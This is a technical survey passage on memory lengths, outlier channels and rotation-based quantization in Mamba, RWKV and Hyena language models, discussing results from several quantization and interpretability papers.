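Mamba's channels have very different memory lengths even before training. Step sizes start between 0.001 and 0.1, and each channel has its own offset inside the softplus. With 16 cells per channel, the half-lives of cells in an untrained layer can range from about 0.4 tokens to 693.

The number of channels that start out slow depends on how the code draws the step sizes. Gu and Dao's paper describes a uniform distribution, while lrnnx, a library with a modified copy of their Mamba code, draws them uniformly on a logarithmic scale. With the logarithmic draw, half of the channels start with a step size below 0.01, compared with 9 percent for the uniform one. A cell with A = −1 keeps more than 5 percent of its content over 2,000 tokens if its step size is below 0.0015. About 9 percent of channels start below that threshold with the logarithmic draw, compared with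 0.5 percent for the uniform one.

An untrained layer can therefore contain many local channels and a few that nearly span the training text, because the starting values are spread out. At the threshold chosen for Mamba-1.4B, about three quarters of the channels would count as global before training if their step sizes came from the logarithmic draw, and about a third if they came from the uniform one.

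These figures leave out the part of the step size that depends on the text. For small step sizes the softplus behaves almost like an exponential, so adding 2.3 to its input multiplies the step size by about ten. A channel that starts with a half-life of 693 tokens could drop to about 70 on some tokens, and one that starts with 70 could rise to about 700. Training also changes the offsets. The step size of 0.0005 in the worked example is below the starting range, so a channel can reach it only through training or through the text.

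Ye and colleagues examined only trained models, so they didn't show which global channels were already slow at the start of training. Gu and Dao expected many different starting values of A to work well, so the exact starting spread may matter little for performance. A researcher could test whether a channel's rank changes during training by comparing its average step size in a saved model with the offset it started from.

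### Decays in RWKV-4

RWKV-4's decays are easier to examine because they don't change with the text. Peng and colleagues plotted the decays of every channel in all 12 layers of their smallest model (169 million parameters). Many decays in the first layer are close to zero, while several in the last layers are equal or very close to one.

A channel with a decay near zero averages only the current and previous tokens, because RWKV-4 gives the previous token the full positional weight of 1 and applies the decay only to tokens before it. The token shift extends this range slightly, because the previous token's key and value also contain part of the token before that. Peng and colleagues suggest that the fast channels in the first layer do local work such as parsing text, but this is a guess, since the plot shows only decay values.

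They also write that the pattern comes partly from training and partly from the starting values. Their formula for the starting values is

−5 + 8 · (i/(d−1))^p,

where i is the channel's number, d is the number of channels, and p rises from 0.7 in the first layer to 2 in the last. Since w cannot be negative, these numbers have to be the logarithm of w. The starting rates therefore run from e⁻⁵, or 0.0067, to e³, or about 20, in every layer, and p determines how many channels are slow.

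| Layer at the start of training | Channels with a decay below 0.1 | Channels with a decay above 0.9 | Half-life of the middle channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 36 percent | 22 percent | 0.7 tokens |
| Last | 15 percent | 59 percent | 14 tokens |

Much of the plotted pattern is already present before training, including the many near-zero decays in the first layer and the slower channels in the last layer.

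The slowest starting decay is 0.9933, which has a half-life of 103 tokens and leaves only 0.1 percent of the original content after the 1,024 tokens of a training sequence. No channel starts out able to span a training sequence, so if some of the decays in the last layers really equal one, training must have raised them. Decays of 0.9933 and 0.9999 are hard to tell apart on an axis from 0 to 1, although their half-lives are 103 and 6,931 tokens. A plot of half-lives on a logarithmic scale would show how much training lengthened those of the slow channels.

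RWKV-4 can learn to use longer contexts with further training. Peng and colleagues continued training a model on sequences of 2,048, then 4,096, then 8,192 tokens, and its loss on the Pile fell as the context grew. They measured loss for the whole model and did not report which decays changed.

### Learned filters in Hyena

Hyena has no decay to read off, so a channel's memory has to be judged from the shape of its filter. Plots for a Hyena model with 18 layers and 153 million parameters show the filters before training and after 130 billion tokens from the Pile. The trained filters have a similar structure and are simpler than their length would allow. The choice of initialization still changed perplexity by up to 5 percent. Models did worse when their filters were too smooth at the start, and also when the filters already resembled typical trained ones.

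Massaroli and colleagues also compared filters before and after training, and measured each filter's complexity with its Hankel singular values. These are the singular values of a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the filter's weight at distance i + j − 1. If they fall off quickly, a sum of a few decaying terms can reproduce the filter, so Massaroli and colleagues use the speed of this fall to estimate how many memory cells the filter needs.

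The number of cells a filter needs is a poor measure of how long a channel remembers. A filter with weights 1, 0.999, 0.999² and so on needs only one cell, because each row of its matrix is a multiple of the first, but its half-life is 693 tokens. A filter that only copies the token at distance 12 needs 12 cells, because its matrix has 12 equal singular values, but it reaches back only 12 tokens. So trained Hyena filters could become simpler without becoming shorter. Hyena's exponential windows account for some of the variation in filter length.

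### From capacity to use

Decays, filters and weight maps show how long a channel could hold information. To test whether a model relies on that memory, researchers have to intervene on the channel, as *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba* (2025) did by ablating long-memory channels.

Peng and colleagues gave a 24-layer RWKV model a prompt about where the Eiffel Tower is. They added noise to the vectors for the tower's name, restored the original values in one layer at one token, and recorded how likely the model was to answer "Paris". The results indicated that layer 4 retrieves the location right after "The Eiffel", and that layer 20 is mainly responsible for carrying it forward to the token where the model needs it. This is evidence that a later layer uses its long memory, but restoring a whole layer can't show whether one channel holds the location or hundreds share it.

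Bhattacharya (2026), in *An Exact Instrument for State Usage in Selective State-Space Models*, measured which memory cells in each Mamba channel contribute to its output. A channel's output at a token is the sum of its cells' contributions, plus a term that skips the memory. Bhattacharya multiplied the contributions of every pair of cells at each token and added up the products over a stretch of text. This gives a small table for each channel, which Bhattacharya can use to calculate the exact error caused by removing any group of cells.

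For example, suppose two cells contribute 3 and −2 at a token. Their own entries in the table are 9 and 4, and the product of their contributions is −6. Removing both cells changes the output by 1, and the squared error from the table is also 1 (9 + 4 − 6 − 6). Looking only at the size of each contribution would suggest a much larger error.

Bhattacharya applied the method to Mamba-1 models with 130 million to 2.8 billion parameters and to Falcon-Mamba-7B, using 1,024-token stretches of prose, code and technical text. He kept 8 of the 16 cells in each channel, choosing either a fixed set with the highest average contribution on other texts or the cells that contributed most on the text being tested. Choosing cells for each text roughly halved the error in each model's most affected layer. The cells that matter therefore change with the text, even though each cell's value of A stays the same.

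To find the cause, he replaced one input-dependent quantity at a time with its average over all texts. In the middle layers of Mamba-130M where the effect was strongest, choosing the cells separately for each text reduced the error to 0.70 times that of the fixed choice. Holding B_t at its average raised this ratio to 0.96, which removed almost all the benefit of adapting to the text. Holding C_t constant raised it to 0.84, while holding Δ constant gave 0.72, close to the normal model.

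Δ plays a small role in the experiment, but the experiment compares cells within a channel, so we can infer little from it about differences between channels. All the cells in a channel share the same Δ at each token, so Δ can affect them differently only through their different values of A. Δ matters a great deal in the maps by Ye and colleagues, which compare channels with one another.

The result complicates the idea that a channel has one memory length. At a step size of 0.01, the half-lives of a channel's cells can range from about four to 69 tokens. If the text makes the layer write mostly to the fastest cell instead of the slowest, the channel's effective memory becomes 16 times shorter without any change in Δ. Every channel in a Mamba-1 layer uses the same B_t, so such a shift can affect all of them at once. The cumulative decay that Ye and colleagues use doesn't capture this, because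 it weights every cell in a channel equally, however strongly the layer writes to it.

Slow cells contributed the most. A cell's energy is the sum of its squared contributions, and in the 130-million- and 790-million-parameter models the typical energy was more than ten times greater among the slowest cells than among the fastest. Slow cells were also the least consistent. Bhattacharya's measure of instability runs from 0, for a cell that is always or never among the top eight, to 1, for a cell that is among them on half of the texts. Instability was about 0.28 for fast cells and 0.78 for the slowest tenth. A cell with an instability of 0.78 makes the top eight on either 27 or 73 percent of texts.

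Some of the evidence for change between kinds of text is weaker. In every layer of every model, the set of top cells differed more between prose, code and technical text than within one of these categories. But in a pilot study, the difference between categories was only 1.28 times the difference within them, short of the 1.5 that Bhattacharya had set in advance as his criterion.

He also removed cells from whole models and measured the effect on prediction. Keeping a fixed half of the cells raised the perplexity of Mamba-130M from 12.4 to 14.2, while using the test text to choose which half to keep lowered it to 11.8. The 11.8 is a best case, because the choice used the tokens the model was trying to predict. Choosing cells using the first half of each text and testing on the second half gave only about a quarter of the improvement over the fixed choice. The important cells change within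 a few hundred tokens, so a label such as "this cell stores the topic" might be accurate in one paragraph and wrong in the next.

The effect of removing cells also depended on the task. Keeping a fixed half of the cells reduced Mamba-790M's accuracy from 63 to 41 percent on LAMBADA, which tests long-range memory. It made almost no difference on PIQA and ARC-Easy, two question-answering tests that need little long-range memory.

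## Outlier channels found by quantization research

Channels differ in the size of their values as well as in how long they retain information. Most measurements of size come from work on quantization, which stores each activation in 8 or even 4 bits instead of 16 so that models can run on cheaper hardware. The simplest method divides the range up to a layer's largest absolute activation into equal steps and rounds every activation to the nearest step.

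Suppose nearly all channels stay between −1 and 1. 8-bit quantization has 127 levels on each side of zero, so the levels are about 0.008 apart. If one channel reaches 50 and all channels share the same levels, the spacing grows to 50/127, or about 0.39. A value of 0.15 in an ordinary channel then becomes 0, a value of 0.3 becomes 0.39, and the ordinary channels use only seven of the 255 levels. Giving each channel its own set of levels would solve the problem but runs badly on current graphics processors, so engineers have looked closely for such outlier channels.

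### Four measuring points in a Mamba-1 layer

Pierro and Abreu (2024), in *Mamba-PTQ*, ran Mamba-130M on part of WikiText-2 and recorded each channel's largest absolute value at the four linear layers of a block. They counted a channel as an outlier if this maximum was more than six standard deviations from the layer's mean. In a normal distribution, about two values in a billion lie that far from the mean, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But a channel can meet this criterion by being extreme on only one token.

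Pierro and Abreu call the recorded values "pre-activations" and don't say whether these values are the inputs or the outputs of the linear layers. The table treats them as inputs, which fits the results better.

| Linear layer | What it reads | Kind of channel | Outliers | Average accuracy with the outliers set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input projection | Residual vector after normalization | Residual | Under 1 percent, mostly consistent across layers | 39.4 percent |
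| Projection to Δ, B and C | Inner vector after the convolution and SiLU | Inner | Under 1 percent, no regular pattern | 46.7 percent |
| Second Δ projection | The R numbers from which the layer computes its step sizes | Neither | Almost none | 51.9 percent |
| Output projection | Scan output after the gate | Inner | Under 1 percent, no regular pattern | 50.8 percent |

With no channels removed, Mamba-130M averaged 52.6 percent.

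The difference between residual and inner channels would explain why only the input projection has a regular pattern. A large value that an early layer writes to a residual channel stays there until a later layer cancels it, whereas inner channels with the same number in different layers are unrelated. Each layer could therefore have its own fixed set of inner outliers without any pattern appearing across layers. If the recorded values were the input projection's outputs, the regular pattern would be in the inner channels, which is hard to explain.

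The second Δ projection takes only the R compressed numbers as input, so the near absence of outliers there doesn't show whether particular inner channels have extreme step sizes.

### What zeroing the outliers shows

Pierro and Abreu then set the outliers to zero at all four points and tested the models on six benchmarks. Average accuracy fell from 52.64 to 40.03 percent in Mamba-130M and from 68.46 to 50.97 percent in Mamba-2.8B. They report these drops as 12.61% and 17.49%, but they are percentage points. Five of the benchmarks are multiple choice, so guessing would average about 37.5 percent. The small model therefore lost about five sixths of its advantage over guessing, and the large one lost more than half.

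Most of the accuracy loss came from the residual channels. Zeroing the outliers at the input projection alone lowered Mamba-130M's score to 39.37 percent, slightly below its score with the outliers removed everywhere. Its accuracy on LAMBADA fell from 44 percent to zero.

When Pierro and Abreu zeroed outliers at the second Δ projection, four of the six scores stayed exactly the same, but HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible ending, fell from 35.25 to 30.80 percent. They may have measured the HellaSwag baseline under different conditions, which would explain part of the fall. If so, the average falls are too large by about 0.7 points in the small model and at most 2.8 in the large one, but the main result still holds.

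A more serious gap is that Pierro and Abreu do not report a control in which the same number of randomly chosen channels are set to zero. Zeroing random channels would probably do much less damage, since under 1 percent of channels is only a handful, but the comparison would show how much of the harm is specific to the outlier channels.

Setting a channel to zero removes its average as well as its variation. *Mitigating the Impact of Outlier Channels for Language Model Quantization* (Nrusimha, Mishra et al., 2024) tracks individual channels of a one-billion-parameter transformer through training. The outlier channels had averages far from zero, while an ordinary channel had values centred on zero. A channel that stays near 40 on every token carries almost no information about the text, but the matrices that read it were trained with that value, so replacing it with zero shifts all their outputs.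 Replacing it with its average would show whether its variation matters. If Mamba's outliers have averages far from zero too, Pierro and Abreu's experiment shows that the model depends on these channels, but not that they carry information.

### Channels that become extreme inside the scan

*Quamba* (Chiang, Chang et al., 2025) measured the activations entering and leaving Mamba's selective scan. The inputs were no larger than about 10, with at most 0.1 percent of them outliers, but the outputs had large outliers. The input and output vectors each have one entry per inner channel, so a channel with an ordinary input can have an extreme output.

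The scan equations narrow down where the difference between channels could come from. All the channels use the same B and C, so a channel can stand out in the output only because of its own input history, its step size, its row of A, or the learned weight that some versions use to add the input directly to the output. Suppose the input x and B stay constant. In the released code, a memory cell then settles at

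Δ B x / (1 − e^(−Δ|A|)).

| Δ | A | Level at which the cell settles | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −1 | 1.0 × Bx | 69 tokens |
| 5 | −1 | 5.0 × Bx | 0.14 tokens |
| 0.1 | −0.05 | 20 × Bx | 139 tokens |

A cell can therefore reach a high level either because it barely forgets or because it erases its memory at every token and writes the new input with a large Δ. An outlier in the scan output could belong to a global or a local channel, and we can't tell which from its size alone.

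The scan is also sensitive to small errors in its input. Chiang and colleagues found that rounding x caused the largest errors in the output, even though x itself is small. They suspect this is because the layer computes Δ, B and C from x, so an error in one inner channel reaches all the others. To limit the error, they set the grid from the 99.999th percentile of x rather than its maximum, and rotate the output before rounding it.

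### Do transformers have the same outliers?

Pierro and Abreu describe Mamba's outliers as the same pattern earlier work found in attention-based models. Chiang and colleagues disagree, reporting that the inputs and outputs of self-attention are relatively smooth.

The two papers may be describing different places in the network. Nrusimha and colleagues counted outliers at several points in their transformer. They used a different criterion, under which a channel is an outlier if its average absolute value is more than six times the average over all channels. Most outliers were in layers that read the residual stream, such as the projection to queries, keys and values. There were almost none at the input to the feedforward block's second matrix, which reads inner activations. Two public models, Pythia-6.9B and OLMo-7B, showed the same contrast.

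Mamba and transformers could therefore both have outliers in the residual stream, while Mamba has additional ones in the output of its scan. This would fit most of the measurements, but not Chiang and colleagues' description of attention inputs as smooth, unless they mean the vectors after the projection to queries, keys and values.

The residual outliers in Nrusimha and colleagues' transformer appeared early in training. Their number rose quickly, then fell gradually and levelled off. This model had no decays or step sizes, so outliers can form without a separate memory for each channel.

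### Heads and memory cells in Mamba-2

All channels in a Mamba-2 head share one decay, so the size of activations might also vary by head. In *SSDi8*, Kim, Ko and colleagues (2026) plotted the vector entering the scan in the 16th block of an 8-billion-parameter Mamba-2. They saw no clear pattern until they grouped the channels by head. The range of values was similar within each head but differed up to fivefold between heads.

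This matches the algebra, in which the Mamba-2 scan distinguishes between heads but not between the channels inside them. However, Kim and colleagues plotted the vector before it went through the scan, so the model must have learned to send inputs of different sizes to different heads, perhaps because their memories work at different speeds. A fivefold difference between heads is much milder than the outliers in the residual stream.

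*Quamba2* (Chiang et al., 2025) used such differences to improve quantization by sorting and clustering the scan's inputs and giving each group its own scale. According to *Late Breaking Results* (2026), these separate scales raised accuracy in Mamba-2 models but helped Mamba-1 only slightly. We would expect grouping channels to help Mamba-1 less because it has no heads, but other differences between the architectures could also explain the result.

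Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Q-Mamba*, examined the memory itself in a Mamba-2 model with 370 million parameters. They found large values in particular channels, at all state indices, and in particular state indices, across all channels. They traced both patterns to the learned weights. If the decay is constant and the residual coordinates are random with equal variance, the variance of the memory cell for state index m and channel c is proportional to

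‖W_B,m‖² · ‖W_x,c‖²,

where W_x,c holds the weights that compute channel c's input and W_B,m holds the weights that compute entry m of the vector B.

For example, suppose channel 7's input weight vector is ten times as long as those of the other channels, and state index 3's B weight vector is five times as long as those of the other indices. Channel 7's memory cells are then typically ten times as large as other channels' cells, cells at index 3 are five times as large as those at other indices, and the cell at channel 7, index 3 is 50 times as large as cells in other channels at other indices.

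Chen and colleagues' quantization method uses one scale for each channel and another for each state index. With some retuning, it reached a perplexity of 12.99 on WikiText-2 with the memory stored in 4 bits, while their baseline methods reached 21.18 even with 6 bits. This supports the idea that the two patterns are largely separate. But the derivation assumes a constant decay, so it can't show how much the decays contribute. This matters less within a head, where all the channels share a decay.

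Large input weights could explain extreme values in a Mamba-2 memory even if memory lengths did not differ. But they would not easily explain Chiang and colleagues' result in Mamba-1, where the inputs to the scan were small and only the outputs were extreme.

### Vision models

Vision versions of Mamba cut an image into patches and scan them in a fixed order. In *PTQ4VM*, Cho, Lee and colleagues (2024) found that the outliers in the inputs to these models' linear layers were in the same few channels for every image. One example is the output projection in the model Vim-Ti, whose inputs are inner channels. So an inner channel can be consistently extreme within a layer, even if its channel number means nothing in other layers. Cho and colleagues caution that the cause may differ from that in language models.

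Storing only Vim-Ti's linear layers in 8 bits lowered its accuracy from 76.1 to 57.8 percent, while storing only its memory in 8 bits lowered it to 6.8 percent.

In *OuroMamba*, Ramachandran, Lee and colleagues (2025) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion about fixed channels. They compared the decays exp(ΔA) and write strengths ΔB in the third layer of Vim-T at sequence positions 0 and 130, and found outliers in different channels at the two positions. *QMamba* (2025) also tracked the decays and memory of a Vim model at different positions.

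The two results don't contradict each other because they concern different quantities. Cho and colleagues looked at activations entering the linear layers, whereas Ramachandran and colleagues looked at two quantities that contain Δ. Mamba recomputes Δ for each channel at each token, so selection should change which channels have the most extreme decays. Decays also lie between 0 and 1, so a channel can have an extreme decay without any large activation. Any claim that outlier channels are fixed, or that they move, therefore needs to specify the vector.

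### Adam and the residual axes

Transformers have outliers too, so part of the explanation must be something the architectures share. One candidate is the Adam optimizer, which Elhage and colleagues also suspected. Gu and Dao trained Mamba with AdamW, a variant of Adam. Adam divides each weight's update by a running average of the size of that weight's gradient. If the gradient for two weights is (3, 0.1), Adam's first step moves both weights by the same amount, along (1, 1). If the network stored the same weights along rotated axes, with one axis pointing along the gradient, Adam would move along the gradient instead.

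Kaul, Ma and colleagues (*From Attention to Activation*, 2024) tested this by training GPT-2 models with 130 million parameters and measuring the kurtosis of their residual streams (a bell curve has a kurtosis of about 3). Their optimizer, OrthoAdam, multiplies each gradient by a fixed random rotation, computes Adam's averages in the rotated coordinates, and rotates the update back. The model keeps its usual axes. Most of these runs also used softmax-1, a version of softmax that lets an attention head's weights on the tokens sum to less than 1, and a normalization with one learned gain for the whole vector.

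| Optimizer and changes to the model | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 140 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp, which keeps only Adam's average of squared gradients | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| Gradient descent with momentum, trained eight times as long | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| Gradient descent without momentum, trained eight times as long | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | 3.0 | 26.8 |
| OrthoAdam with ordinary softmax | 323 | 27.3 |
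| OrthoAdam with one learned normalization gain per channel | 381 | 26.7 |

The first five rows support the explanation that Adam causes the outliers. OrthoAdam is as fast as Adam and almost exactly matches its perplexity, but removes the heavy tails. This result agrees with Elhage and colleagues' experiment with fixed random rotations.

The last two rows show that Adam is not the only cause of outliers. When the normalization had a separate gain for each channel, OrthoAdam gave a higher kurtosis than Adam, which gave 230. A step that treats each channel separately can therefore produce outliers even when the optimizer has no preferred axes. Mamba has no softmax, but its RMSNorm has these gains. Kim and colleagues attribute some of the outliers in Mamba-2 to RMSNorm and deal with them by moving the gains elsewhere in the model.

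Kaul and colleagues also found that the largest weights in their models tended to be those acting on the outlier channels. Chen and colleagues found something similar in Mamba-2, where the outliers belong to channels whose weight vectors have large norms. The same optimizer could have produced both patterns.

If Adam creates the outliers, they may not represent anything. The same channels are extreme for every input, so Kaul and colleagues suspect they are artefacts that don't correspond to any feature of the text. In their largest comparison, a GPT-2 with 1.4 billion parameters reached a perplexity of 13.3 with OrthoAdam and softmax-1, and 13.4 without those two changes, so a model can do as well without outliers. A model that has already learned to rely on them could still fail when a researcher sets them to zero, as Mamba did.

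### How to separate the optimizer from the scan

Kaul and colleagues trained only GPT-2 and Llama2 models, so their results don't show what OrthoAdam would do to Mamba. The direct test would be to train two Mamba-1 models on the same data, one with Adam and one with OrthoAdam, both with single-gain normalization. If the optimizer causes the residual outliers, they should vanish in the OrthoAdam model. If the large values in that model's scan output remain, something inside the layer must produce them.

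That result would not show that the scan causes the outliers, because SiLU and the gate also treat the inner axes differently from other directions. In one of Elhage and colleagues' rotated transformers, the heavy tails disappeared from the residual stream but returned in the coordinates where the layers computed. A second pair of models could therefore use the same optimizer and differ only in the scan, with separate step sizes and rows of A for each channel in one model and a single shared set in the other. If outliers appeared only in the model with separate parameters, they would be an effect of the scan. Mamba-2 partly shares these parameters across channels, but it differs from Mamba in too many other ways for a clean comparison.

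Without any new training, researchers could compare the largest scan output of each inner channel in a trained Mamba-1 layer with the channel's average Δ, its row of A and the norm of its input weights. If large outputs go with large input-weight norms and are unrelated to Δ and A, that would favour the optimizer as the cause of the outliers. If they go with small |A| or very large Δ, that would favour the scan.

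RWKV and Hyena would be useful comparisons, and Pierro and Abreu suggested extending their analysis to RWKV, Mamba-2 and hybrid models. RWKV-4's token shift already treats each residual channel separately, so its residual outliers might survive a change of optimizer that removes them in a transformer. Hyena has a separate filter for each inner channel but no step size Δ, so the step-size effect in Mamba's released code could not cause large values in Hyena's output.

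## What happens when the channels are rotated before quantization

Engineers who store activations in 8 or 4 bits can handle outlier channels by rotating the activation vector before rounding it, so that each new channel is a mixture of the old ones. Rotating also makes it possible to test which axes a model depends on, because any part of the computation that can run in the rotated coordinates does not need the original axes.

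### The Hadamard rotation

Most of these methods use a Hadamard matrix. For m channels, its entries are all 1/√m or −1/√m, with the signs arranged so that the matrix preserves lengths and angles. With two channels, it turns (a, b) into ((a + b)/√2, (a − b)/√2).

Because all entries have the same size, the matrix spreads a large value evenly across the channels. For example, a vector might have 1,024 channels, with one at 50 and the others between −1 and 1. After the rotation, the outlier adds or subtracts only about 1.6 (50/32) in each channel. The largest value falls to between 3 and 4, and the spacing of 8-bit levels shrinks from 0.39 to about 0.03.

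The next matrix then undoes the rotation. If X holds the activations, W is the matrix that reads them and Q is the rotation, then

XW = (XQ)(QᵀW),

because QQᵀ is the identity matrix. Engineers compute QᵀW once and store it in place of W. The output stays the same until rounding begins.

*QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) moved the normalization gains of Llama 2 transformers into the weights, then rotated the whole residual stream with one matrix before quantization. With weights, activations and cached keys and values all in 4 bits, the perplexity of the 7-billion-parameter model rose from 5.47 to 6.10. SmoothQuant, which rescales channels instead of mixing them, raised it to 83.12. The quantized 70-billion-parameter model averaged 76.0 percent accuracy on six tests, compared with 77.1 percent at full precision.

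QuaRot builds its residual rotation into the weights, so every layer reads and writes rotated vectors. This confirms in practice that the transformer's architecture has no preferred residual axes. The feedforward block needs a second rotation, which the model computes at run time just before the block's last matrix. This second rotation is weaker evidence, because any vector can be rotated before it is multiplied by a matrix, even if the steps that produced it depend entirely on the original axes, as the block's elementwise nonlinearity does.

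Neither result would tell a researcher what a single channel means. Rotation leaves every feature direction intact and changes only its coordinates.

### Rotating Mamba-2 around its scan

Wei and colleagues adapted the method to Mamba-2. They merged rotations into the embedding table, the input and output projections and the final prediction matrix, so the residual stream stays rotated. They also added a rotation, computed at runtime, between the second normalization and the output projection. The outliers there appeared in different channels for different tokens, which makes a fixed scale for each channel less useful.

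The scan was harder. Wei and colleagues write its update as

h_t = Ā ⊙ h_(t−1) + B̄ ⊙ X_t,

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Multiplying both sides by a Hadamard matrix H gives

h_t H = (Ā ⊙ h_(t−1))H + (B̄ ⊙ X_t)H.

To run in rotated coordinates, the layer would instead need

h_t H = Ā ⊙ (h_(t−1)H) + B̄ ⊙ (X_t H).

The last line follows from the one before it only if the channels that H mixes have equal decays. Wei and colleagues concluded that the scan cannot be rotated, and quantized it in its original coordinates. That conclusion is too broad for Mamba-2, because rotations within a head meet the equal-decay condition.

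At 8 bits, rotation made little difference. With 4-bit weights and activations, plain rounding lowered the average accuracy of a 2.7-billion-parameter Mamba-2 from 60.2 to 51.6 percent, while the rotated model scored about 56 percent. In an ablation, rotation accounted for 4.3 points. SmoothQuant, which rescales the channels without mixing them, recovered almost as much accuracy, reaching 55.5 percent. Rotation had a clearer advantage in perplexity on LAMBADA, with 6.48 against 8.26 for SmoothQuant and 17.46 for plain rounding. The full-precision model scored 4.10.

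### Why a plain Hadamard rotation can leave Mamba unbalanced

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *MambaQuant*, found that QuaRot's rotation worked less well on Mamba-1 and its vision versions than on transformers. They traced the problem to correlated channels. Let λ_j be the variance of the data along its j-th principal direction, where the principal directions are the perpendicular directions along which the data are uncorrelated, and let K hold these directions as columns. After a Hadamard rotation, the variance of new channel l is

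Σ_j (HᵀK)²_{l,j} λ_j.

Every squared weight is 1/m, so if the original channels are uncorrelated, all the new channels have equal variance. If they are correlated, the rotation can make the variances less equal. For example, it turns two channels with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9 into channels with variances of 1.9 and 0.1.

Xu and colleagues therefore first rotate the data onto its principal directions (the Karhunen–Loève transformation) and then apply the Hadamard matrix, which gives every channel the average variance. They estimate the principal directions from sample inputs and merge the combined rotation into the weights. Merging requires a matrix on each side of the rotated vector, with no elementwise operation between them. Mamba-1 has two such places, the residual stream and the short vector of R numbers between the two matrices that compute Δ. The axes of that short vector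 are as arbitrary as the hidden axes of the two-matrix network W₂W₁x.

Near SiLU and the scan, Xu and colleagues first equalize the channels by smoothing, which divides each channel by a constant and multiplies the constant back in later. SiLU does not allow even this, as the algebra showed. They replaced it with a version that has its own constant s for each channel,

v / (1 + e^(−sv)).

If the gate's weights are divided by s, this function receives v/s and returns SiLU(v)/s, and the output projection then multiplies by s to restore the original scale. The rescaling works only because the function was changed to fit it.

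In the scan, they smooth the 16 state indices rather than the inner channels. Scaling each memory cell by its own constant works with any set of decays, so B can absorb the division and C the multiplication, apart from a correction at the first token. The model then applies one Hadamard rotation across the 16 cells of each channel and, before the output projection, another across the 5,120 inner channels of Mamba-2.8B. Both rotations come after the scan's update, so the scan still runs in the original axes.

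The table gives accuracy on ImageNet for the vision model Vim-T and average accuracy on five tests for the language models.

| Model and precision | Full precision | Plain rounding | QuaRot | MambaQuant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vim-T, 8-bit | 76.1 | 37.4 | 59.3 | 75.6 |
| Mamba-790M, 8-bit | 54.8 | 44.9 | 51.6 | 53.8 |
| Mamba-2.8B, 8-bit | 62.2 | 58.4 | 59.3 | 62.1 |
| Mamba-790M, 4-bit weights | 54.8 | 35.4 | 40.0 | 45.8 |
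| Mamba-2.8B, 4-bit weights | 62.2 | 54.8 | 58.5 | 58.5 |

The ablations suggest that quantization loses accuracy in different places in the two kinds of model. In a fine-tuned Vim-T that scores 78.3 percent at full precision, the merged rotations raised 8-bit accuracy from 32.4 to 47.7 percent, and the smoothing and live rotations after the scan and gate raised it to 77.8, so most of the loss came from inside the layer. In Mamba-790M, most of the gain came from the merged rotations, which raised accuracy from 44.2 to 51.3 percent, and the remaining steps brought it to 53.8. An ordinary Hadamard rotation in the merged places gave 50.8 percent, so correlation between channels mattered little in this model.

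The survey *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) recommends a similar division for Mamba, with a live Hadamard rotation on the scan output and the combined rotation for the gate and output projections. The input to the output projection is still hard to quantize in newer models that combine Mamba and attention layers. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a report on such models, rejects 4-bit activations there because 27.6 percent of the values would fall below the rounding limit, and it names rotation as one possible remedy.

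Merging the smoothing and rotation factors into the weights is harder in RWKV. *RWKVQuant* (2025) attributes this to nonlinear operators, which prevent the merge and so add computation. Algebraically, the token shift should also prevent it in the residual stream, even though the shift is linear, because it blends the current and previous tokens in a different proportion for each channel.

### Rotating the memory itself

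*LinQuant* (Tumma, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) derives which changes of basis the memory table allows. For rotations of the memory table's key axis, it reaches the same condition as the commutation argument. In Mamba-2, the state indices act as key channels, with B as the key and C as the query. The table below includes Kimi Delta Attention, the update used in the hybrid model Kimi Linear. This update combines the delta rule with a separate decay for each key channel.

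| Design | Rotate the key axis | Rescale the key axis | Rotate or rescale the value axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gated linear attention | Only within a block of tokens | Yes | Yes |
| DeltaNet, Gated DeltaNet | Yes | No | Yes |
| Kimi Delta Attention | Only within a block of tokens | No | Yes |

With separate decays, the channels on the key axis can be rescaled but not mixed. The delta rule reads the table with the same key it writes with, so rescaling the key would change the value returned, but mixing the channels is still allowed. "Within a block" means that the layer can apply the decays to the keys and queries and then rotate them, but has to carry the table forward unrotated.

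Experiments on small models trained for the purpose agreed with the algebra. Rotating the key axis reduced quantization error in models with no decay or one decay per head, but had little effect in models with separate decays. Tumma and colleagues also added key-axis rotation and rescaling to the 8-bit Mamba-2 scan that Kim and colleagues had built, which lowered the perplexity of an 8-billion-parameter Mamba-2 from 7.62 to 7.44. The same model had a perplexity of 7.38 with only its weights quantized, so the changes removed most of the increase caused by quantizing the activations and the scan.

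The same freedom to rotate affects attempts to shrink Mamba-2's memory. *Balanced State Subspaces with Spectral Rank Allocation for Mamba-2 State Compression* (2026) notes that earlier work still scores each of the original memory cells to choose which to keep. Those cells are only one choice of axes, and the scan works the same way with many others.

### Free axes that still stand out

An axis that the equations leave free can still matter in a trained model. *Quantizing Recurrent Language Models Is Easier Than You Think* (Nazari, Tumma and colleagues, 2026), from largely the same group, examined the memory table during text generation, when the layer rounds the table again after every token. The value axis is free in all of these designs, yet its channels differ greatly in size. With an 8-bit table in Nemotron-H, whose recurrent layers are Mamba-2, the median loss rose by 0.0001 with one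 scale per value channel and by 6.5 with one scale per key channel.

Rotating the key axis sometimes made the stored table worse, although it reduced the error of any single rounding. Each rounding takes its scale from a table that already contains errors, and larger errors widen the scale, which makes the next rounding coarser. When Nazari and colleagues took the scales from a full-precision copy instead, most of the penalty disappeared. Some remained in Qwen3.5, whose Gated DeltaNet equations allow the rotation. Training had made that model's key axes distinct. Without rotation, the errors often fell on key channels that the queries barely read, and rotation spread them onto channels that the queries do read.

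They also trained 1.3-billion-parameter models that differ only in the sequence mixer, and measured how much quantizing the weights and activations to 4 bits raised perplexity. All the models below normalize their queries and keys.

| Sequence mixer | No rotation | Residual stream rotated | Feedforward activations rotated | Both, plus the mixer's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax attention | +92.3% | +37.8% | +46.5% | +11.1% |
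| Linear attention, no decay | +111.4% | +48.1% | +54.0% | +12.5% |
| One decay per head | +56.6% | +40.3% | +24.7% | +11.9% |
| One decay per key channel | +45.0% | +32.6% | +18.3% | +9.3% |

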